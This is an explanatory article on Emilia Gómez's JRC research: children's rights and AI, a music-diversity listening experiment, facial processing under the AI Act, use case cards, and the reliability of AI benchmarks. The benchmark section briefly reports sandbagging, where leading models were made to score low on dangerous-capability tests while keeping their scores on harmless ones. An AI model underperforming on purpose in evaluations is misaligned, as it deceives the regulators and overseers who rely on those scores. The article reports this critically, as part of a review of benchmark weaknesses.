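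Young people and policymakers stressed education, while researchers stressed the effects on children's thinking and development. The comparison rests on 85 questions and topics in total, so a few could change the ranking. The young people were also a selected group, since all ten in the April workshop had already served as youth ambassadors for a safer internet. At least three were 18 or older, although the report defines a child as anyone under 18. Charisi and colleagues acknowledge that younger children, the age group in the robot experiments, are not fully represented. They also left out industry's perspective.

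### Guidance on chatbots and smart speakers

*Guidelines to Develop Trustworthy Conversational Agents for Children*, a separate paper by Escobar-Planas, Gómez and Martínez-Hinarejos (2022), covers conversational agents in more detail and offers advice for developers. Marina Escobar-Planas also worked on the rights report. The three reviewed the research on opportunities and risks, and worked with a panel of experts from several disciplines to adapt existing ethical guidelines for AI to children. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their views after seeing those of the others.

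Their starting point was that companies design these products for adults, although children use them too. According to the rights report, speech recognition works less well for children because they have higher voices, make grammatical mistakes and invent words. Children may also treat a talking device as a friend, trust it too much and tell it private things. The report adds that a smart speaker should respond differently to a small child than to an adult who asks it to buy something. This work predates ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022.

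### Twelve weeks of electronic music

The rights report also warns that recommender systems may keep showing children the same kind of content, because the software looks for items similar to those a user already likes. Lorenzo Porcaro studied how more variety in music affects adult listeners. In *Diversity in the Music Listening Experience*, Porcaro (2022) concluded from focus group interviews that diverse recommendations can make people aware of nuances in music they do not know or do not like. The paper proposed following listeners over time, and noted that people of other origins and social backgrounds might answer differently.

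Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo then ran such an experiment, with partial support from HUMAINT, and reported it in *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners* (2022). They recruited 110 people in Portugal, Italy and Spain through an online platform. Most were between 18 and 32, and none listened to electronic music very often or knew it well.

For the first four weeks, the participants listened to music as usual. In the next four, they heard a three-minute mix every weekday, 20 in all. They then went four more weeks without recommendations, so that the researchers could see whether any effect lasted. The researchers analysed the answers of the 94 people who took part regularly.

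Diversity here meant variety from one day to the next. The high-diversity group heard a different genre of electronic music in each of the 20 sessions, including ambient and electroacoustic music. The low-diversity group heard only trance, an energetic dance style. The researchers built the mixes with a neural network that turns each track into a set of numbers, placing similar-sounding tracks close together. Each mix combined 45-second clips of four neighbouring tracks, which kept every session coherent in both groups. They left out popular tracks, so the music was mostly unfamiliar.

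Variety had its clearest effect on curiosity. After each session, participants could open a playlist of the full tracks, for no extra pay. In a typical session, 15 people in the varied group did so, compared with 9 in the trance group. The median number of playlist views was 11.5 for the varied group and 3.5 for the trance group. The varied group liked the music somewhat less, yet some of its members explored the playlists even after sessions that most of the group disliked. The statistical test treated the 20 sessions as separate observations, although the same people took part throughout, so a few very curious listeners could account for part of the gap.

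To measure openness, the researchers asked participants whether they were willing to listen to an hour of electronic music once a month, once a fortnight, once a week, twice a week or every day. The number of yes answers gave a score from 0 to 5. Openness rose slightly by the end of the four weeks of music (p = 0.05), but a month later the rise was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.16). Porcaro and colleagues concluded that the effect fades quickly once the recommendations stop. The median score was already 4 at the start, which left little room for a rise.

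According to the paper's summary, diversity made listeners more open, but the comparison of the two groups found no significant difference (p = 0.73). The claim is based mainly on people who were not open to an hour of electronic music a week at the start but were later, and the varied group had twice as many of them as the other group. Because everyone in the study heard electronic music, the study also cannot show how much openness would have changed without it.

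A timed word-sorting test measured whether people associated electronic music with pleasant or unpleasant words. Scores moved slightly towards neutral and were still closer to neutral a month later, with no clear difference between the groups. Porcaro and colleagues interpret this as listeners letting go of earlier positive or negative associations. But the test used genre names such as "vaporwave", and nobody told the participants which genres they were hearing, so many of the names may still have meant nothing to them. Individual results also changed a lot from one test to the next, and when a measure is that unstable, people with extreme first scores will often score nearer the middle later.

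Some beliefs about the music did change. At the start, 79% of the varied group disagreed that electronic music mostly uses acoustic instruments. After the sessions only about half did, and the change was still there a month later. The trance group hardly changed its mind, which makes sense because trance rarely uses such instruments. By the end, the varied group also agreed more strongly that electronic music has many styles and suits different situations, though participants rated their earlier opinions on those questions from memory after the study. Ideas about tempo, danceability and singing changed little in either group.

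Porcaro and colleagues point out that people rarely listen as the participants did, with full attention in a quiet place. Both the listeners and much of the music came from Western countries, so the results may not apply elsewhere. The 20 sessions added up to only an hour of music, apart from what people chose to explore. That was enough to make listeners curious and to correct a few ideas about a genre, but a month of follow-up is too short to show a lasting change in taste. Because of technical problems, the researchers had listening records for only 66 accounts, which they used to describe people's habits. On average, these participants played 1,479 tracks over the twelve weeks, of which only 56 were electronic.

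## How did the work enter EU law, and what does Gómez argue in public?

Gómez's work moved closer to lawmaking in April 2021, when the European Commission proposed the AI Act, which sets duties according to the risk of a system's use. ELLIS Alicante's *Emilia Gómez*, a biography written soon after the proposal, lists her at the JRC as leader of HUMAINT, a role she had held since 2018, and as scientific coordinator of AI Watch, the Commission's initiative to monitor the development, uptake and impact of AI in Europe. She also sat on Spain's national AI council and an OECD expert group.

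By 2024 her team was also working as part of the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT), which gives technical support for enforcing EU rules on online platforms. The biography for Gómez's talk *The MIR field* (2024) calls her a senior scientist and says her team supports the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms. In April 2025, the Joint Research Centre's *A musical approach to AI regulation* (2025) introduced her as a team leader in its Algorithmic Transparency Unit. In a conference notice that December, the Joint Research Centre (2025) still called her the HUMAINT team leader, so the two titles probably describe the same job.

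The team's stated purpose has also grown beyond its original aim of understanding how AI affects people. By March 2026, the Commission's Knowledge4Policy page described the team as supporting the EU priority to "boost AI adoption and innovation" while prioritising safety and fundamental rights. Its listed tasks still include understanding AI, alongside methods for trustworthy AI and scientific advice on EU policy. Studying AI's effects can conflict with boosting adoption, because a finding that a product is harmful gives people a reason not to adopt it.

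### Sixty uses of facial processing

The same face identification software can help a robot recognise the person in front of it or help police search a crowd. The AI Act mostly regulates how AI is used, so these two uses can carry very different legal duties. In *The landscape of facial processing applications*, Hupont, Tolan and colleagues (2022) worked out what the draft law would mean for software that analyses or alters faces. Gómez was the last of the four authors.

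They found 37,194 research papers from 2012 to 2021, but only 211 named an application and reported a concrete experiment or deployment. They also searched the websites of 183 companies. They listed a use only if at least three papers, or one company with a related product, supported it. The final list of 60 uses included 20 ways of identifying people, 18 of recognising emotions and 7 of sorting people into categories such as age or sex.

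The draft Act had four risk levels. It prohibited some uses of AI and set strict requirements for high-risk ones. For others, it required that people be told they were dealing with AI, and it added no duties for the rest.

| Use | Risk level in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|
| Police identify people live in a public place | Prohibited, with exceptions such as a search for a missing child |
| Police identify people afterwards from recordings | High |
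| Border officials use emotion recognition as a lie detector | High |
| A car's safety system checks whether the driver is drowsy | High |
| A shop sorts its customers by age and sex | Transparency |
| Someone makes a deepfake video | Transparency |
| A school takes attendance by face | Minimal, but high if it penalises absent students |
| An artwork responds to viewers' emotions | Minimal |

The researchers based these levels on their own reading of the draft as it stood in June 2022, and they warned that the text could still change. The final Act also bans building facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping of images from the internet or security cameras, as the think tank Future of Privacy Forum explains. In 2022, Hupont and colleagues described web scraping as the usual way to collect faces for training, and their recommendations dealt with the quality and documentation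 of such datasets.

They found that some high-risk uses, including searches for a particular person, were already well established on the market, although the technology was not ready to meet the law's requirements. The draft required "error free" data, but even in an automatically cleaned collection of 42 million faces, up to 10% (4.2 million) had wrong labels. Common accuracy scores could also mislead. In the field's most widely used test set, 74% of the images are labelled as men, so a program that always answered "man" would score 74%.

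### A use case card for a scene narrator

A company must know its product's risk level before it can know its duties. Hupont, Fernández-Llorca and colleagues (2024), again including Gómez, designed a form to help with this in *Use case cards*. Each card has a diagram of who uses the system and for what, and a table that describes one use in words. The team based both on the Unified Modelling Language, a long-established standard for describing software.

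Two Commission policy experts with legal training, three Commission scientists and an outside design expert developed the cards in a two-day workshop. They added the facts that determine the risk level: the type of product, the area of application, and whether the system performs a safety function. They also added a field for the UN Sustainable Development Goals that the use supports.

One of their examples is a phone app for people with visual impairments. The user wears goggles with a camera and presses a button to take a picture, and a synthetic voice then describes the scene. It might tell the user that four people are in the room and the one on the left is John.

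| Field | Entry for the scene narrator |
|---|---|
| Context of use | The user has installed the app and registered some familiar faces |
| Development goals | Good health and well-being; reduced inequalities |
| Type of product | Software |
| Safety component | No |
| Application areas | Social assistance; remote biometric identification |
| Main user | A person with a visual impairment |
| Other people affected | Familiar people and strangers in the picture |
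| Main steps | Detect objects and people, read text, recognise familiar faces, describe the scene aloud |
| If the picture is poor | Ask the user to take another |
| Open issues | Only for people with visual impairments; the provider keeps no pictures and does no marketing with the results |

In the draft, remote biometric identification was a high-risk area, but social assistance was not. The app is high-risk because it can recognise John, and a provider would have to remove face recognition to avoid the stricter duties.

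Eleven experts then judged three completed cards, including this one. On a scale from 1 to 5, the cards averaged 4.09 for ease of understanding and 3.82 for giving enough information to assess the risk. Five of the eleven missed at least one important field, and some confused the system with its uses. All of them had experience with the AI Act, so the result shows little about how a small company without legal staff would manage. Hupont and colleagues planned to test the cards with providers and users next. They presented the cards as a first check of the risk level, since a high-risk system needs much more documentation than a card provides.

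### Choosing the Act's terms

The Commission built its proposal around the intended purpose of a system. The scene narrator has a clear purpose, but a large language model can be used to answer a shop's customers or in medicine. When ChatGPT became popular in late 2022, lawmakers had to fit technology with many changing purposes into that framework, according to Aspen Digital. In June 2023 the European Parliament added the term "foundation model" to the text for the first time, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), and proposed duties for such models whatever their risk category.

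Fernández Llorca, Gómez and colleagues compared how the Commission, Parliament and Council versions of the AI Act, from before the final agreement, treated four terms: AI system, general purpose AI system, foundation model and generative AI. Engineers and lawyers both needed to be able to use the definitions, and the researchers wanted to help them understand each other.

The researchers relied largely on the distinction between a model, which takes an input and produces a prediction or other output, and a system, which combines one or more models with the interface, data connections and other parts people need to use them. They concluded that the law should define a foundation model by its general-purpose capabilities, measured with standard evaluations. They also argued that a definition of "AI system" that lists content among its outputs already covers generative AI, and that not all generative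 AI relies on foundation models.

The outcome was close to both positions. The Act regulates "general-purpose AI models", a category that *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes as largely synonymous with foundation models. The compromise text also aligned its definition of an AI system with the OECD's, which includes content among the outputs, so the OECD is the more direct source for that wording. Gómez belonged to an OECD expert group on AI, but that alone does not show that she worked on the definition.

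The JRC credits her team with scientific evidence that helped inform and refine the Act, but doesn't tie that evidence to a particular article of the law. The dates also limit the influence the papers could have had, since the facial processing survey came out 14 months after the Commission's proposal and the use case cards appeared after negotiators reached a provisional agreement in December 2023. Neither paper identifies a provision that it changed. The clearest documented link is the workshop on the cards, where two policy experts closely involved in the Act worked directly with the scientists.

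The Act has been in force since 1 August 2024 (CDBF, *AI systems and general-purpose AI model*), and its bans have applied since 2 February 2025 (Biometric Update, *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*). The difference between models and systems now also matters for AI agents. If a company builds an agent on another firm's general-purpose model, the other firm has duties for the model, and the company may have separate duties for the agent.

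### Are benchmarks good enough for regulators?

To apply the Act, regulators have to measure what AI can do, and benchmarks are one of the tools it gives them. Benchmarks are meant to help show that high-risk systems are accurate and robust, and to help decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. HUMAINT had also relied on them to rank occupations by their exposure to AI. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviewed criticisms of benchmarks. All seven authors worked at the JRC: Maria Eriksson, Erasmo Purificato, Arman Noroozian, João Vinagre, Guillaume Chaslot, Gómez and David Fernández-Llorca.

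The researchers started from well-cited critical papers, then followed their reference lists and the later work that cited them. They found about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 whose main subject was problems with benchmarks, more than half of them from 2023 or later. Papers that proposed a new benchmark were not included automatically, because many of them leave the basic assumptions of such tests unquestioned. The method suits a broad survey of criticism, but the choice of starting papers affects what it finds. It also can't show how common each fault is, since the researchers were not looking for benchmarks that work well.

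They grouped the problems under nine headings. One of the most basic is that a test may not measure what people think it measures. In one study, a program seemed to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays, but it had learned to spot the chest drains that doctors use to treat them. Its performance fell by more than 20% when researchers removed the images with drains. Vague concepts such as fairness or stereotypes cause a similar problem, because a score means little if nobody has defined what it should measure. Many safety benchmarks also correlate strongly with general capability, so a developer could present a more capable model as a safer one.

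Models may also have seen the test answers in training. In 2023 GPT-4 regularly solved easy programming problems that a competition website had published before 5 September 2021, but none of the easy ones added later. Of 30 models in another study, only nine came with a report on how far their training and test data overlapped. Developers can also make models score low on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. Researchers got leading models to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities without lowering their scores on harmless ones, and a company could do the same to avoid regulation.

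Other faults come from how the field works. Most benchmarks cover text, often only in English, and test a model once, without the people who will use it. A study of 24 leading language model benchmarks found that only four provided the scripts needed to repeat the results. Some tests become standard because developers used them to test a popular model, and others lose their value when most models reach top scores. When researchers compared medical benchmarks with what clinicians wanted from AI, the tasks clinicians requested most urgently had no benchmark.

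Eriksson and colleagues advise regulators not to make benchmarks the only or even the main proof that a system is safe. They also warn against trusting a benchmark because many papers cite it, since academics often cite tests for reasons unrelated to practical use. They want standard methods for judging whether a benchmark is trustworthy for a given purpose, rather than a single set of standard tests. They mention possible fixes, such as hidden test data, tests that change over time and human examiners, but are unsure how well these work and how widely developers will adopt them.

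### Music, fairness and general AI

Gómez often explains regulation through music. Her TEDAI talk in San Francisco begins with a concert that young musicians gave in the Royal Palace of Seville. The performance depended on long training, practice and coordination, and she argues that AI needs a similar structure. According to the JRC's account of the talk, people are enthusiastic about AI in healthcare and education but have little patience for assessing its risks.

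She gave a more concrete example in her 2022 interview with Mols. Teachers can use AI to analyse students' progress, but a system that grades music students in exams has to be fair and transparent. The draft Act also treated systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk. She also told Mols that her field still had no good definition of what makes two songs similar. Eriksson and colleagues later described a similar difficulty in benchmarks that try to measure loosely defined concepts.

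Her team's research follows from the same view. Hupont and colleagues describe trustworthy AI as an approach that considers law and ethics "right from the start" of development. Developers put this into practice when they fill in a use case card, which requires them to think about possible misuse. Gómez also thinks it matters who develops AI. Universitat Pompeu Fabra's *Interview with Emilia Gómez* (2021) quotes her telling Catalan radio that "if a team is diverse, the results are more inclusive". She had made a similar argument about music software in 2016.

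In May 2025 she returned to the university to give the opening keynote, on AI-generated music, at a workshop with speakers from research and industry, including Sony AI. The AI Act requires providers of certain audio-generating systems to make the output identifiable as artificial. According to Universitat Pompeu Fabra's *Generative Music in the Context of Trustworthy AI* (2025), the university is working with the EU on technical ways to do this through a research chair it shares with BMAT, the company Gómez co-founded.

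In September 2018 the newspaper *El Mundo* published an interview with Gómez headlined (in translation) "Artificial general intelligence is science fiction", as Universitat Pompeu Fabra reported at the time. It is unclear from the headline whether she thought such AI was impossible or only far away. The headline looks dated in late 2026, because companies now use general-purpose models to build agents that plan, use software tools and carry out tasks on their own. In her later work on the AI Act, Gómez treats general-purpose AI as something lawmakers already have to deal with, although the legal term covers much more than AI that matches people at almost everything.

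### The burden on companies

The case against strict regulation is that companies have to pay for legal advice, documentation and assessments before a product earns anything. A large firm can spread these costs over more sales than a start-up can. According to Table.Media's *AI Act dispute over foundation models and GPAI before the trilogue*, France opposed tough rules for foundation models during the final negotiations and wanted "regulated self-regulation"; Germany and Italy had supported its position. Unclear rules add to the cost. An adviser to the European Parliament, quoted in MLex's *EU AI Act to lead to period of legal uncertainty*, expected problems with the Act's definitions and the number of authorities enforcing it. The adviser thought Britain's sector-by-sector approach might work better.

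HUMAINT's research supports part of this case. Small and medium-sized firms made up 66% of the companies in the facial processing survey, and they contributed most to uses with a clear social benefit, such as helping people with disabilities. They also had less access to data than the big technology companies. If a small provider removed face recognition from the scene narrator to avoid the high-risk duties, the product could no longer tell blind users which of their friends are in the room.

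Gómez argues that regulation and innovation should be balanced, with scientific evidence guiding how. The survey likewise recommends that policymakers weigh opportunities against risks and make it easier for innovative small firms to enter the market. The comparison with music supports having some structure, but it can't show how strict the rules should be. That depends on what the rules cost firms and how much harm they prevent, which neither the survey nor the work on use case cards measured.

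Workshop participants suggested a public collection of the cards, so that a small company could look up a similar product and see its likely risk level. This would lower the cost of finding out which duties apply, but not the cost of complying with them.
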